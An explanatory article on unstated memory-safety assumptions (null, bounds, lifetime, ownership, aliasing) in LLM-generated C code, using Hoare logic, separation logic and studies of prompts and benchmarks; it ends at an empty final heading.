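# Unstated safety assumptions in LLM-generated code and how to make them explicit

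## What a safety assumption is, and when it is implicit

An implicit safety assumption is a condition that code needs in order to run safely but that nobody wrote down. When a programmer adds a function written by a large language model to an existing program, the function may do exactly what the programmer asked and still depend on such a condition. For example, it may be safe only if a certain memory address is valid, or if another part of the program later releases a block of memory. People also leave these conditions unwritten, and most of the vocabulary for them comes from decades of work on human-written code. Much of that code is in C, the language of the Linux kernel and much other systems software. A C function's declaration records very little about how to use the function safely.

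### Memory, pointers and undefined behaviour

When one function in a C program calls another, the first is the caller and the second is the callee. Each location in memory has a numbered address, and a pointer is a variable that holds such an address. Dereferencing a pointer means reading or writing the memory at that address. The expression `*p` refers to the memory that `p` points to, and `u->score` refers to the field `score` in the record that `u` points to. A pointer can also hold the special value null, meaning "no address".

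A C program uses the heap, a common pool of memory, for data that has to outlast the function that created it. The program calls `malloc` to get a block of memory and `free` to give it back. If no memory is available, `malloc` returns null. Failing to free a block is a memory leak, using it after freeing it is a use-after-free, and freeing it a second time is a double free. C leaves the programmer to keep track of all this, and its types don't help, because a valid pointer to an integer has the same type, `int *`, as a null pointer or a pointer to a freed block.

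Leaks aside, these errors are undefined behaviour, meaning that the C standard "imposes no requirements" on what happens next. A crash is the usual result of dereferencing a null pointer, but the standard does not guarantee one, and the secure-coding rules of SEI, the Software Engineering Institute, point to a case in which attackers used a null dereference to run their own code on Linux. The reason for leaving so much undefined is largely cost. Svoboda, in *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language* (2025), a draft for the C standards committee, takes the assignment `a[x] = 0` on an array of five elements. To catch a bad `x`, the program would have to check every access and keep track of the size of every array. C does neither, so the line contains what Svoboda calls an "implicit contract" that `x` lies between 0 and 4. Compilers rely on that contract:

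```c
int a[5];
if (x < 0 || x >= 5)
    y = 0;
a[x] = 0;
```

A compiler may delete the `if` statement here because it has an effect only when `x` is out of range, and in that case the last line makes the behaviour undefined anyway. So an unwritten condition can change the machine code the compiler produces.

By August 2026, the committee had voted to remove 45 undefined behaviours from the next version of the language, according to *Ghosts and Demons* (Uecker, 2026). Access to memory outside its lifetime is still undefined, and Uecker expects that removing this undefined behaviour will require a memory-safe mode that programmers would have to switch on.

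Programmers look for memory errors mainly with static analysis, which examines source code without running it, and fuzzing, which runs the program on many automatically generated inputs and checks for failures. *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (Engler, Chen and colleagues, 2001) notes one advantage of observing a running program, which is that every path it takes is possible and every value is known. But this reveals nothing about paths that no test takes. Neither method can determine whether a single function is safe until someone specifies what its callers may pass to it.

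### Preconditions and Hoare triples

The standard way to fix this is a precondition: a statement of what must hold when a function is called. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), introduced a notation for it, which programmers now write as

{P} C {Q}

This Hoare triple means that if the precondition P is true before the code C starts, the postcondition Q will be true when C finishes. For example:

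{x ≤ 9} x := x + 1 {x ≤ 10}

Hoare's rule for assignments gives the precondition mechanically, by replacing the assigned variable in the postcondition with the assigned expression. For the assignment x := x + 1 and the postcondition x ≤ 10, the precondition is x + 1 ≤ 10, or x ≤ 9. Code that needs no precondition gets the precondition "true", which every state satisfies.

Hoare attached a reservation that matters a great deal for memory errors: the postcondition holds only if the program terminates successfully. A program that dies on a bad address never does. On this reading the triple {true} \*p = 10 {\*p = 10} would pass even though `p` might be null, because the runs that crash do not count against it. (Hoare left pointers out of the 1969 system as a source of "real difficulty".)

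Separation logic, an extension of Hoare's system that O'Hearn, Reynolds and others developed around 2000, closes this gap by giving the triple a stronger meaning. As O'Hearn explains in *Separation Logic* (2019), a valid triple also guarantees that C never touches heap memory outside the part that P describes, apart from memory that C itself allocates. Any run that starts in a state satisfying P and ends in a memory fault makes the triple false. The lecture slides *An Introduction to Separation Logic* put it as a slogan: "Well-specified programs don't go wrong." The triple above is now false, and the correct one is

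{p ↦ –} \*p = 10 {p ↦ 10}

where p ↦ – means that p points to an allocated cell with any content at all. The condition for safety has become part of the precondition.

A function's contract consists of its preconditions and its postconditions, which are what it guarantees on return. Contracts let people and tools check a large program one function at a time, without rereading the body of every function that each one calls. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (Li and Song, 2026) describes the usual procedure. When checking a caller, the verifier takes each callee's contract as given, confirms that the caller establishes the callee's precondition before the call, and relies on the postcondition afterwards.

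### Functional and non-functional properties

The functional behaviour of a piece of code is what it computes. Its non-functional properties include whether it runs without a memory error. In software engineering, "non-functional" also covers speed, usability and more, but work on generated code sometimes narrows it to memory safety. *Whose fault is it anyway?* (Lin, Costea and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in this narrower sense. It is the paper that framed the problem as a mismatch between the assumptions in generated code and the requirements of the code around it.

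Code can satisfy safety properties without satisfying functional ones, or the reverse. A sorting function that returns every list unsorted but never touches memory it should not is safe but functionally incorrect. One that sorts every list correctly but dereferences a null pointer when it gets no list is functionally correct but unsafe. The specifications differ too. For a function that deletes a binary tree, O'Hearn's safety specification needs only the precondition that a tree exists at the given address and the postcondition that no memory remains there. It does not mention the data in the tree. A functional specification for copying a tree must include the data, since the copy must represent the same tree as the original.

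### Two safe functions, one unsafe program

Suppose a program already contains `find_user`, which looks up a user's record by number and returns null if there is no such user. A programmer asks a language model for a function that sets a user's score to zero, and then calls the two together:

```c
struct user *find_user(int id);      /* existing code */

void reset_score(struct user *u) {   /* generated code */
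    u->score = 0;
}

reset_score(find_user(7));
```

`find_user` is correct. It touches no invalid memory, and returning null for "not found" is common practice in C. `reset_score` is also correct when it receives a valid record. But if user 7 does not exist, the last line dereferences a null pointer.

Their triples show where the fault lies:

{true} u = find_user(id) {u is null, or u points to a record}

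{u points to a record} reset_score(u) {u->score is 0}

Hoare's rule of composition allows two pieces of code to run in sequence if the postcondition of the first guarantees the precondition of the second. Here the postcondition, "null or a record", is weaker than the precondition, "a record", so the rule does not apply, even though each triple is valid alone. A null check in the caller or inside `reset_score` would repair the program, and the logic gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

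*Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* (Le, Raad and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in human-written code from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A function called `app_malloc` to get a block of memory and wrote to the block without checking for null. When the researchers reported this, a maintainer replied that there was no error, because `app_malloc` stops the whole program if memory runs out and so never returns null. But the maintainer was thinking of the wrong function. The codebase contained two functions named `app_malloc`, in different files, and the one in the researchers' error trace could return null. The maintainer then accepted the report and changed the second `app_malloc` so that it stopped the program too. The calling function itself did not change, because its safety depended on which `app_malloc` it called.

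### The definition

A safety assumption is a condition that must hold for a piece of code to run without a safety error. A safety error is a leak or a memory fault, such as a null dereference, an out-of-bounds array access, a use-after-free or a double free. The assumption is implicit if it appears in neither the prompt nor the code's interface. The interface is whatever a programmer can learn about a function without reading its body: its name, types, documentation and annotations (machine-readable notes in the source code).

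Separation logic makes this precise for memory faults. Let f be the function and S everything that the prompt and the interface state about the situation in which f runs. If the triple {S} f {true} is valid, the stated conditions rule out memory faults and f has no implicit assumption. Otherwise, the implicit assumption is the weakest condition A for which {S and A} f {true} is valid. A must be the weakest such condition because a condition that nothing can satisfy would also make the triple valid. For `reset_score`, S is little more than the type `struct user *`, and A is that `u` points to an allocated record. Making the assumption explicit means adding A to S.

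A function can leak memory without faulting, so the missing assumptions also include which memory is still allocated when the function returns and who must free it. An assumption can therefore concern what happens after the call. It can also concern the functions that the code calls, as with `app_malloc`.

A function can rely on an assumption without having a bug. Le and colleagues describe a function whose whole body is `*x = 10`. It crashes on a null pointer, but their analyser does not report it, because the function "may simply have an implicit precondition" that callers never pass null. They call such an error latent. If a caller does pass null, the result is a manifest bug, which no longer depends on the calling context. Li and Song make the same distinction and keep obligations on callers as contracts. By contrast, `a[42] = 0` on an array of five elements is a bug regardless of what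 the callers do.

The definition covers only conditions that are not specified in the prompt or the interface, so an author cannot excuse just any crash as an unstated assumption. If, according to the prompt, a pointer may be null and the code dereferences it unchecked, the code violates its specification and has an ordinary bug. For leaks, the line between a bug and an unstated assumption is partly a matter of convention. Le and colleagues report latent leaks as well as manifest ones, reasoning that a leak is very rarely the caller's fault.

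Conversely, a requirement of the existing code is something the surrounding program needs from the generated function. If the caller still uses the record after `reset_score` returns, `reset_score` must not free it. A version that freed the record would break the program, even if the function were safe in itself.

Design choices are a separate category, although *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) also counts them as implicit assumptions. One example is whether a search function returns the numbers it found or their positions. A wrong guess about that gives a wrong answer, but in C it need not cause a memory error. Design choices can still affect safety. For example, `reset_score` is dangerous to call because `find_user` is designed to return null for a missing user.

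### In what sense code "assumes" anything

Taken literally, only someone with a mind can assume something, and one tradition in bug-finding does describe code in terms of what the programmer believes. Engler and colleagues built tools that look for programmers' "beliefs", by which they mean facts implied by the code. For example, a programmer who wants safe code and dereferences `p` must believe that `p` is not null. In one Linux driver, they found a function that reads a field through a pointer called `tty` and, three lines later, tests whether `tty` is null. The read implies a belief that `tty` is not null, while the test implies a belief that it might be. These beliefs contradict each other, so a tool can flag the function without knowing which is correct. Checks of this kind found hundreds of errors in Linux and OpenBSD.

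Inferring a belief from code is much less reliable when the code is generated. Whether a language model has beliefs about a pointer is an open question, and if a programmer asks it, the reply is only more generated text. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (2026) points out that a model's explanation of why a pointer is probably not null does not prove that the pointer is not null. The paper treats memory safety as a set of obligations. Every dereference, access and call to `free` imposes a condition that someone must show to hold, regardless of who or what wrote the code.

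The definition above therefore depends only on how code behaves. Code assumes a condition if it can commit a safety error when started in a state where the condition fails. Anyone can check this by running the function in such a state or by reasoning about it, without knowing what its author intended. In the Linux driver, the read alone makes "`tty` is not null" an assumption. The later null test is good evidence of what the programmer was thinking, but it comes too late to protect the read, and the standard even allows a compiler to delete it.

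A behavioural definition does not distinguish a decision from an oversight. If a programmer leaves out a null check because every caller already has one, and a model produces the same line without regard to the callers, the code has the same assumption. That seems right for safety purposes, because the caller's duty is the same in both cases. Under this definition, the same source code can also have different assumptions on different platforms. Svoboda notes that some implementations of C define what happens when a program dereferences a null pointer or writes outside an array. Whether the operation is still an error on those implementations depends on the behaviour they define.

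## The kinds of assumption: null, bounds, lifetime, ownership and aliasing

Safety assumptions about memory in C come in five main kinds: nullability, bounds, lifetime, ownership and aliasing. Two pointers alias when they give access to the same memory. The following function, which replaces the label of an item, depends on assumptions of all five kinds:

```c
struct item { char *label; };

void set_label(struct item *it, const char *text, size_t len) {
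    free(it->label);                /* line 1 */
    it->label = malloc(len + 1);    /* line 2 */
    memcpy(it->label, text, len);   /* line 3 */
    it->label[len] = '\0';          /* line 4 */
}
```

Line 1 releases the old label. Line 2 allocates a block for the new one, with room for the zero byte that ends a C string. `memcpy` then copies `len` bytes from `text` into the block, and line 4 adds the zero byte. A `size_t` value holds a size and cannot be negative.

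Given a valid item, a valid text and enough memory, this works. A caller has to ensure the following:

| Kind | What must hold when the call starts | Error if it does not | Code that shows whether it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nullability | `it` is not null | Null dereference | Usually the lines just before the call |
| Bounds | `text` has at least `len` readable bytes, and `len + 1` does not overflow | Out-of-bounds read or write | The code that created the buffer and computed `len` |
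| Lifetime | `it`, `text` and any old label refer to memory that nobody has freed | Use-after-free or double free | Everything that ran between the allocation and the call |
| Ownership | The old label is null or a heap block that only this item will free | Invalid free, double free or use-after-free | Every place that stores or copies the pointer, including code that runs after the call |
| Aliasing | `text` does not point into the old label | Use-after-free | The order of the lines in `set_label`, and the arguments of each call |

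The function meets some requirements itself. Line 4 writes to position `len`, so it needs a block of `len + 1` bytes, which line 2 requests. For each requirement, Li and Song ask whether the function meets it or leaves it to its callers.

Other classifications differ. Lin and colleagues' tool, SILC, handles null dereferences, leaks and use-after-free, but not bounds errors. Li and Song treat initialised memory as a separate kind.

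### Nullability

Line 1 reads the field `label` through `it`, so `it` must not be null. This assumption is the easiest to spot because a single dereference creates it. It is also easy to check, since a caller can compare the pointer with null before the call, and `set_label` could do the same.

The field `label` is different because it may be null by design, since a new item has no label yet. Line 1 allows this. The Open Group's *free* (2024), a page of the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems that defers to the C standard, specifies that `free` does nothing when it receives a null pointer. But a function that passed the same field to `strlen` to measure the label would need it to be non-null. Whether a pointer may be null therefore depends on where the program uses it as well as on the pointer itself. Li and Song's contracts can record either that a pointer must not be null or that it may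 be. Recording that it may be null is useful because a contract that doesn't mention null could just mean that nobody considered it.

Lin and colleagues treat freeing a null pointer as an error, which the C standard allows. Under their rule, `set_label` would require every item to have a label already, so a new item could never get its first one.

### A null pointer with length zero

Many programs store a string as a pointer and a length, and use a null pointer and a length of zero for the empty string. When such a program copies an empty string into a label, it calls `set_label(it, NULL, 0)`, and line 3 calls `memcpy` to copy zero bytes from a null pointer.

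Calling `memcpy` with null pointers and a length of zero is undefined behaviour in C23, the current C standard, even though there is nothing to read. C23 requires that pointer arguments "shall still have valid values" when the length is zero, and null is not a valid value. *Allow zero length operations on null pointers* (Popov and Ballman, 2024) proposed that the C standards committee accept null in this case. The committee agreed in October 2024, according to *Handling C2Y zero-length operations on null pointers* (Myers, 2024). The change is now in the draft of the next standard, C2Y, which still leaves calls with a nonzero length, such as `memcpy(NULL, NULL, 4)`, undefined.

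*C2Y Schedule* (Seacord, 2026) proposes publishing that standard in December 2029, but the change can take effect earlier. According to Red Hat's *Making memcpy(NULL, NULL, 0) well-defined* (2024), the committee, WG14, also recommended that compilers and libraries apply it to older versions of C. In November 2026, WG14 provisionally accepted an extension to cases the original change had missed, such as printing zero characters of a null string with `printf`.

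Under the old rule, GCC, a widely used C compiler, treated a call to `memcpy` as proof that both pointers were non-null and deleted null checks that came after it. Clang, another compiler, deliberately did not. A later GCC patch, *Use nonnull_if_nonzero attribute rather than nonnull on various builtins*, limits the inference to calls with a nonzero length. `set_label` doesn't test `text` after line 3, so an older GCC would probably do no harm inside the function. But compilers often merge a small function into its caller, and if the caller tests `text` for null after the call, GCC could delete that test.

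Under the new rule, a single condition covers both nullability and bounds for `text`, which must have at least `len` readable bytes. A null pointer has none, so null is acceptable exactly when `len` is zero, and the table needs no separate null condition for `text`. The most vocal opposition to the change came from people concerned with static analysis, according to Red Hat's account. A tool could previously report every null pointer passed to `memcpy`, but now it must also check the length. The condition is harder to state for functions with more than one size. In the discussion that Myers started, one developer asked whether `qsort`, which takes a number of elements and the size of each, should accept null when only the element size is zero.

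This rule affects one of Lin and colleagues' main examples. An existing program passes a buffer and its size to a generated function, which copies the buffer with `memcpy`. The program then frees the buffer, sets the pointer to null and the size to zero, and later makes the same call again. Lin and colleagues class the second call as a null dereference. In the simplified code they print, however, that call copies zero bytes from a null pointer, which is undefined in C23 but defined under the new rule. Their summary of the generated function treats every null buffer as an error, which is stricter than the new rule requires.

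### Bounds

Line 3 reads the bytes from `text[0] ` to `text[len - 1]`, so all of them must be in memory that the program may read. A C pointer does not carry the size of the memory it points to, so `set_label` cannot check `len` against the buffer's size. To see whether a call is safe, a reader has to find the code that created the buffer.

Callers can at least see from a length parameter that length matters. *CNnotator* (Byrnes and Dodds, 2026) includes one test function with a length parameter and one without. `array_3(int *arr, int n)` sets `n` elements of an array to 7, so it needs elements 0 to n − 1. `initGlobalArray(int *globalArray)` always writes five elements, because a constant at the top of the file is 5. A caller who sees only the second function's declaration cannot know that an array of four elements is too short.

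A stated bound can also be too strong. If a contract for `array_3` required 2n elements, the function would be safe, but the contract would rule out callers whose arrays have exactly the n elements it needs. Byrnes and Dodds accept such overstatement, partly because the right amount of memory "often depends on calling context". The implicit assumption is the weakest sufficient condition, which here is n elements.

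Line 2 creates a less obvious bounds condition. Adding one to the largest `size_t` value gives zero, so if `len` is that value, line 2 calls `malloc` with a size of zero and line 3 tries to copy an enormous number of bytes into the result. An unchecked error can produce this value of `len`, even though a text that long would fill the whole address space. Many C functions return −1 to report an error, and converting −1 to `size_t` gives the largest value. A caller that reads some input and passes the result as `len` without checking for an error can therefore trigger the overflow.

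*AutoACSL* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) looks for such conditions systematically by collecting the arithmetic operations that involve a function's inputs and asking a language model for preconditions that prevent them from failing. In the paper's example, `array_average`, the line `sum += a[i]` creates the condition that the running total fits in an `int`, and `sum / size` creates the condition that `size` is not zero. The same approach applied to `len + 1` gives the condition that `len` is less than the largest `size_t` value. Overflow of an `int` is itself undefined behaviour, whereas a `size_t` is defined to wrap round to zero, and the memory error occurs only when line 3 copies the data.

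### Lifetime and ownership

`it` and `text` must refer to live memory. Line 1 frees the old label, so the old label must also refer to live memory or be null. According to the Open Group's page on `free`, the argument must be null or a pointer that `malloc` or a similar function returned and that the program has not freed since. Passing anything else is undefined behaviour.

A label can fail this condition even if the program has not freed it. It may point to a string literal such as `"untitled"`, which is not on the heap, or into the middle of a heap block. Or the program may have created the item with `malloc` and never set the label field. `malloc` does not clear the memory it returns, so the field contains arbitrary bits, and line 1 passes them to `free` as if they were an address. Li and Song put this last case in a separate category, initialised memory.

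Even if line 1 can safely free the label, an error may follow later. Suppose the program copies an item `a` with `struct item b = a;`. C copies the pointer but not the text, so both items refer to the same block. `set_label(&a, "new", 3)` frees that block without an error, but `b.label` now refers to freed memory, and a call to `set_label` on `b` would free the block a second time. The label was live heap memory when the first call started, as line 1 requires, but the code also assumed that no other code would use or free the block afterwards.

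Two threads that call `set_label` on the same item can cause a double free in a similar way. The Open Group's page requires calls that allocate or free the same memory to take effect in a single order, but both threads can still read the old pointer before either frees it.

(Some tools use "ownership" in a broader sense. In CN, the contract language that Byrnes and Dodds use, a function owns memory while it has permission to read and write it. `array_3` takes ownership of the array on entry and returns it on exit, although it never frees anything.)

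### Why ownership and lifetime are harder to see

A program can test whether a pointer is null because null is a value. Freeing a block does not change the pointers to it, so the check `if (it != NULL)` succeeds for a pointer to a freed item. C has no test for whether a pointer is still live or which code must free the block.

Nullability is also more stable, because once a function has checked that a local pointer variable is not null, the variable normally stays non-null until the function assigns to it again. But any function that runs in the meantime could free the memory it points to through another copy of the pointer. To rule this out, a reader has to look inside those functions and the functions they call. Li and Song note that an operation's safety often depends on facts that come from one function and pass through several others before reaching the operation. For ownership, the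 reader also needs to know what the program does after the call.

Byrnes and Dodds are less concerned, describing many patterns of memory use as tedious for people to work out "rather than truly difficult". The problem can still be hard to see locally, because the tedium comes from the amount of code to read. Most of their test programs were under 50 lines, short enough for a reader to look at every caller, but nobody can do that for each pointer in a large program.

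### Structs whose members must be freed first

Ownership also affects how a program destroys a struct that contains pointers. The program has to free an item's label before the item itself. Freeing the item first would make reading `it->label` a use-after-free, and freeing only the item would leak the label.

Lin and colleagues describe a generated function that correctly frees five members of a struct called `t_client` before freeing the struct itself, but doesn't free a sixth member, `cpi_query`. It still improved on an earlier version by a human programmer, which freed none of the members. The generated function avoids a leak only if `cpi_query` is null or something else frees the memory it points to.

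Freeing every pointer in the struct would also be wrong. The `next` field of `t_client` points to the next client in a list, and freeing it would destroy a client that the program still needs. A pointer's type in C does not show whether the struct owns the memory it points to, so a reader has to check how the rest of the program fills and uses each field.

Adding `set_label` can introduce this problem. Suppose every label has so far been a string literal, so the existing code correctly destroys an item by calling only `free(it)`. The first call to `set_label` on an item with a literal label then tries to free the literal. If the item starts with a null label instead, the call succeeds, but the new label leaks when the existing code destroys the item. Each function makes sense under its own convention about who owns the label, but neither declaration records that convention.

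### Aliasing

Suppose a caller wants to remove the first character of a non-empty label:

```c
set_label(it, it->label + 1, strlen(it->label) - 1);
```

Each argument is valid on its own. `it` is not null, the old label is live heap memory, and `text` has `len` readable bytes. But `text` points into the old label, so line 1 frees the memory that line 3 then reads. Checking the arguments one at a time will not reveal the error, because the condition depends on how two arguments relate.

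The `const` in the declaration of `text` stops `set_label` from changing the characters through `text`, but not from freeing them through `it->label`.

Replacing `memcpy` with `memmove` would not help in `set_label` either, because the source no longer exists when the copy starts. `memmove` is the usual alternative when objects overlap. The C standard leaves `memcpy` undefined in that case, a rule that WG21, the C++ standards committee, quotes in its list of library issues. The Open Group's *memmove* (2024) specifies that `memmove` allows overlap by copying as if through a temporary array.

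Changing the order of the lines does help:

```c
void set_label(struct item *it, const char *text, size_t len) {
    char *copy = malloc(len + 1);
    if (copy == NULL)
        return;                     /* keep the old label */
    memcpy(copy, text, len);
    copy[len] = '\0';
    free(it->label);
    it->label = copy;
}
```

This version copies the text before it frees anything, so `text` can safely point into the old label. It has the same declaration and does the same job as the original, but without the aliasing assumption. That assumption came from the original's implementation, and a reader could not find it in the declaration or a description of the task.

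Overlap does not always cause a memory error. Zhou, Luo and Xu (2026), in *AutoFraming*, a paper on generating contracts with a language model, discuss a function, `parse_value(buf, len, eaten)`, that adds the first two numbers in the buffer `buf` and stores the sum where `eaten` points. After checking that `len` is at least 2 and that neither pointer is null, it does the work in two steps:

```c
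*eaten = buf[0];             /* store the first number */
*eaten = *eaten + buf[1];    /* add the second number */
```

If `buf` contains 3 and 5, the function should store 8. But the call `parse_value(buf, 2, &buf[1])` makes `eaten` point to the second number. The first assignment overwrites the 5 with 3, so the function stores 3 + 3 = 6.

That call accesses only valid memory, so non-overlap is an assumption about functional correctness here, whereas in the original `set_label` it is a safety assumption. The wrong number could still lead to a memory error if the caller used it as an index or a length.

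The example also shows how a contract can miss an assumption and still pass verification. An earlier tool, Preguss, generated a contract for `parse_value` that required `buf` to be readable and `eaten` to be valid. A verifier fully proved the function against this contract, even though the overlapping call meets both requirements. Zhou and colleagues add a precondition that `eaten` must lie outside the first `len` elements of `buf`. This rules out the bad call, but it is stronger than the sum requires, because a caller only has to avoid `&buf[1]` to get the right result. With `&buf[0]` as the third argument, the function stores 3 where there is already a 3, then adds 5 and correctly gets 8, although it overwrites the first number in the buffer.

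Two pointers can safely overlap if a function only reads through them. Zhou and colleagues therefore require separation only when the function writes through both pointers, or writes through one and the other affects what it writes. They also leave out pairs whose types make overlap unlikely, such as pointers to `int` and `double`, unless the function converts between types or accesses individual bytes. Such a rule would catch the error in `set_label` only if it counted freeing memory as writing to it.

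### Conditions that no caller can meet

The original `set_label` also assumes that `malloc` succeeds. If `malloc` returns null, the copy at line 3 is an error for any nonzero `len`, and line 4 writes through a null pointer even when `len` is zero. No argument the caller passes can prevent this. A caller could try allocating and freeing `len + 1` bytes just before the call, but another thread might allocate that memory first.

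This is an assumption about the environment, meaning the allocator, the compiler and the platform, whereas the conditions in the table are assumptions about callers. A caller can meet those conditions by checking or choosing its arguments and by controlling what the rest of the program does with the same memory, although that may take a lot of work. The precondition should therefore include assumptions about callers but not assumptions about the environment, which callers have no means of establishing.

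The distinction affects what counts as a bug. Lin and colleagues' rules give `malloc` two normal outcomes, a new block or null. If both can happen, no precondition on callers makes the original `set_label` safe, so the missing check is a bug in the function itself. But the same code would be safe if the allocator stopped the program when memory ran out, as one of OpenSSL's two `app_malloc` functions did. Someone who reads only `set_label` cannot tell which case applies.

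The rewritten version removes the assumption by checking the result of `malloc`. But the function returns nothing, so it does not signal to the caller that the label is unchanged.

In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a generated function that copies a buffer checks whether its allocation failed and returns an out-of-memory code if so, but it never checks the buffer pointer supplied by the caller. In the other, a function that frees a client calls `safe_calloc` for temporary memory, and the lines printed in the paper don't check the result. The name suggests that `safe_calloc` handles failure itself, which would make a check unnecessary, but a reader would have to look it up to be sure.

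The environment can also change what callers have to do. With an older GCC, `set_label(it, NULL, 0)` is undefined behaviour, so a caller that wants an empty label should pass a pointer to an empty string. The caller can pass null if the compiler and library follow the new rule.

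## Why prompts leave these conditions out, and how models fill the gap

A programmer who wants `set_label` might ask a language model for "a function that replaces an item's label with new text". This request describes the task but mentions none of the conditions the function needs. Such omissions have several causes, some better supported by evidence than others.

### Prompts describe tasks

In conventional development, people turn requirements into a design and the design into code, and they can notice gaps at each step. Wu argues that a language model combines these steps into one and fills any gaps silently. The generated programs in Wu's benchmark contained an average of 3.8 unstated assumptions each, including design choices.

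People also keep prompts short on purpose. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a common habit of starting with a minimal prompt and adding an instruction whenever the output goes wrong. This catches faults that show up in the first few outputs, but a missing null check causes no trouble until a caller passes null, so nobody has a reason to add an instruction about it.

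Yang and colleagues also measured the effect of leaving requirements out of prompts. They collected 60 requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products) and wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements. Omitting a requirement lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average. Even so, in 41.1% of cases the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for formatting requirements but 22.9% for requirements that apply only in particular circumstances, such as a warning about the weather. A null check also matters only in particular circumstances, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how models handle unstated null checks, although none of the three tasks involved writing code.

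### The person prompting may not know the conditions

In the `t_client` example, the prompt specifies a function that "frees the memory used by the client in the proper order", but it does not mention `cpi_query`, the field that the generated code leaked. Lin and colleagues point out that a reader unfamiliar with the project might not know the field exists. Even someone who knows a project well can get such details wrong, as the OpenSSL maintainer did by confusing two functions with the same name.

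These are single cases, and researchers have rarely measured directly what people know when they write prompts. Yang and colleagues found that models met 65.2% of the requirements from existing developer prompts even when the prompt omitted them, so developers often state things the model would do anyway. This suggests that developers are poor at choosing what to state, but it doesn't show whether they knew about the conditions they left out.

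### The interface does not record the conditions

If a prompt leaves out a condition, a model might still find it in the surrounding code. But a C declaration records few such conditions, and an ordinary object type in Java does not show whether a value may be null. *Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open models on 230 tasks from real Java projects. Each prompt contained a description, the method's signature and some context from the project. The researchers read 400 generated methods that had fewer conditions than the human-written originals. Over 90% of the faults they found were missing checks, most often null checks. This is consistent with models omitting checks because the interface does not record the conditions, but models this small (at most about 7 billion parameters) may also miss conditions that it does record.

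*Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) offers a more controlled comparison, from web programming. Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands, built the same web service with eight frameworks, and every version was run against the same tests. About half of the test assertions passed with Express, Koa and Flask, whose interfaces are explicit, and about a quarter with Django and FastAPI, which rely more on implicit conventions.

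However, Hono came last at 18.5%, even though its interface is much like Express's. Dente and colleagues suspect that training data contains few examples of the adapter Hono needed in their setup. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of the models' familiarity with a framework from that of unwritten conventions.

### Benchmarks test only well-formed inputs

Researchers compare coding models by their scores on benchmarks, which are sets of programming tasks with tests. Two common benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, include preconditions as assertions in the reference solutions to filter out invalid test inputs. According to *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), ill-formed inputs can cause undefined behaviour, so it is unreasonable to judge generated code on them. This is fair when testing what a function computes, since a function is not at fault when its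 caller breaks a precondition. But the resulting score doesn't measure how the code handles bad inputs.

Lim, Hahn and colleagues (2026) turned the same assertions into tests in *ContractEval*, a benchmark of 364 Python tasks, each with inputs that deliberately break the preconditions. (The first version of the paper, from October 2025, called the benchmark PACT.) One task has three preconditions: both inputs are strings, they have equal length, and they contain only zeros and ones. To build the bad inputs, a language model translates each precondition into a logical constraint. An SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of constraints, then searches for inputs that break some preconditions and meet the rest. To break only the length condition, for example, it could return `"01"` and `"1"`.

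The solver is useful because some combinations of broken and satisfied conditions are impossible. Another task requires every element of a list to be a string and every string to consist of digits. No list can break the first condition and still satisfy the second, because the digit check fails on anything that isn't a string. Without the solver, a language model still produced lists such as `[123, "456"]` for this combination.

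Lim and colleagues tested five open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3. With an ordinary prompt, the models solved 75–82% of the tasks at the first attempt, but contract satisfaction, which measures how often the code rejects an invalid input with an assertion error, was 0%. For example, one task is to check whether a list of numbers contains duplicates. A typical solution also accepts a string and returns a plausible answer.

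Contract satisfaction rose to 23–41% when the prompt stated the preconditions. It reached 49–53% when the prompt also included a few invalid calls and the error each should cause, though the share of tasks solved fell to 70–73%. In one task, a function generated from such a prompt checked its inputs correctly but no longer performed a required step, squaring the first number in the list.

The 0% means that the models add no suitable assertions unprompted, but some of the programs may still fail safely. An assertion is only one way to reject an input, and the ordinary prompt contains no request for one. In Lim and colleagues' example, the prompt states that both inputs must be strings, and the generated code checks their lengths but not their types. If a caller passes the number 2.0, the code still stops with a type error, because Python cannot take the length of a number, but a type error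 earns no credit.

The scores for prompts that state preconditions are also open to interpretation. In Hoare's sense, a precondition is something a function may rely on, so stating one in the prompt could be a reason to leave the check out. ContractEval instead treats each precondition as something the function must enforce. A C function cannot enforce preconditions on lifetimes or buffer lengths.

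Lim and colleagues show that common benchmarks conceal missing checks. If companies train models to do well on tests that never use a bad input, the benchmarks might also lead models to omit checks, but they did not test this in the experiment.

### Nearby code and common patterns

A language model writes code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. When the prompt doesn't establish whether a pointer may be null, those probabilities still determine whether the model writes a null check. They depend on the code the model was trained on and the code already in its context.

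Lin and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o tended to adopt the memory handling of similar functions in the prompt, which made its code safer. But imitation helps only if the same convention applies to the new function. For example, the surrounding functions might replace labels without freeing the old ones because every existing label is a string literal. If `set_label` did the same, it would leak any old label that was on the heap.

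Dente and colleagues tested whether agents could infer a project's conventions from its code. They removed 20 features from working web services and had the agents put them back. The best model, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 50–55% of attempts, depending on the software that connected it to the project. The tasks were also difficult for other reasons, so the failures cannot all be attributed to misread conventions.

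When nearby code doesn't indicate what to write, models tend to follow the most common pattern in their training data. Li and colleagues found that where a check was missing, `if` was among the model's three most probable tokens in 69% of cases. Their setup always chose the most probable token, so an `if` ranked second or third was never generated. They conclude that the models implicitly recognise the need for a check, but the ranking alone doesn't establish this. Many Java methods begin with `if`, so the token might rank highly whether or not a check was needed.

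Default behaviour of this kind can change when a company updates its model. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. A programmer who relies on a model to add null checks unprompted may not get them from the next version.

### Adding checks everywhere

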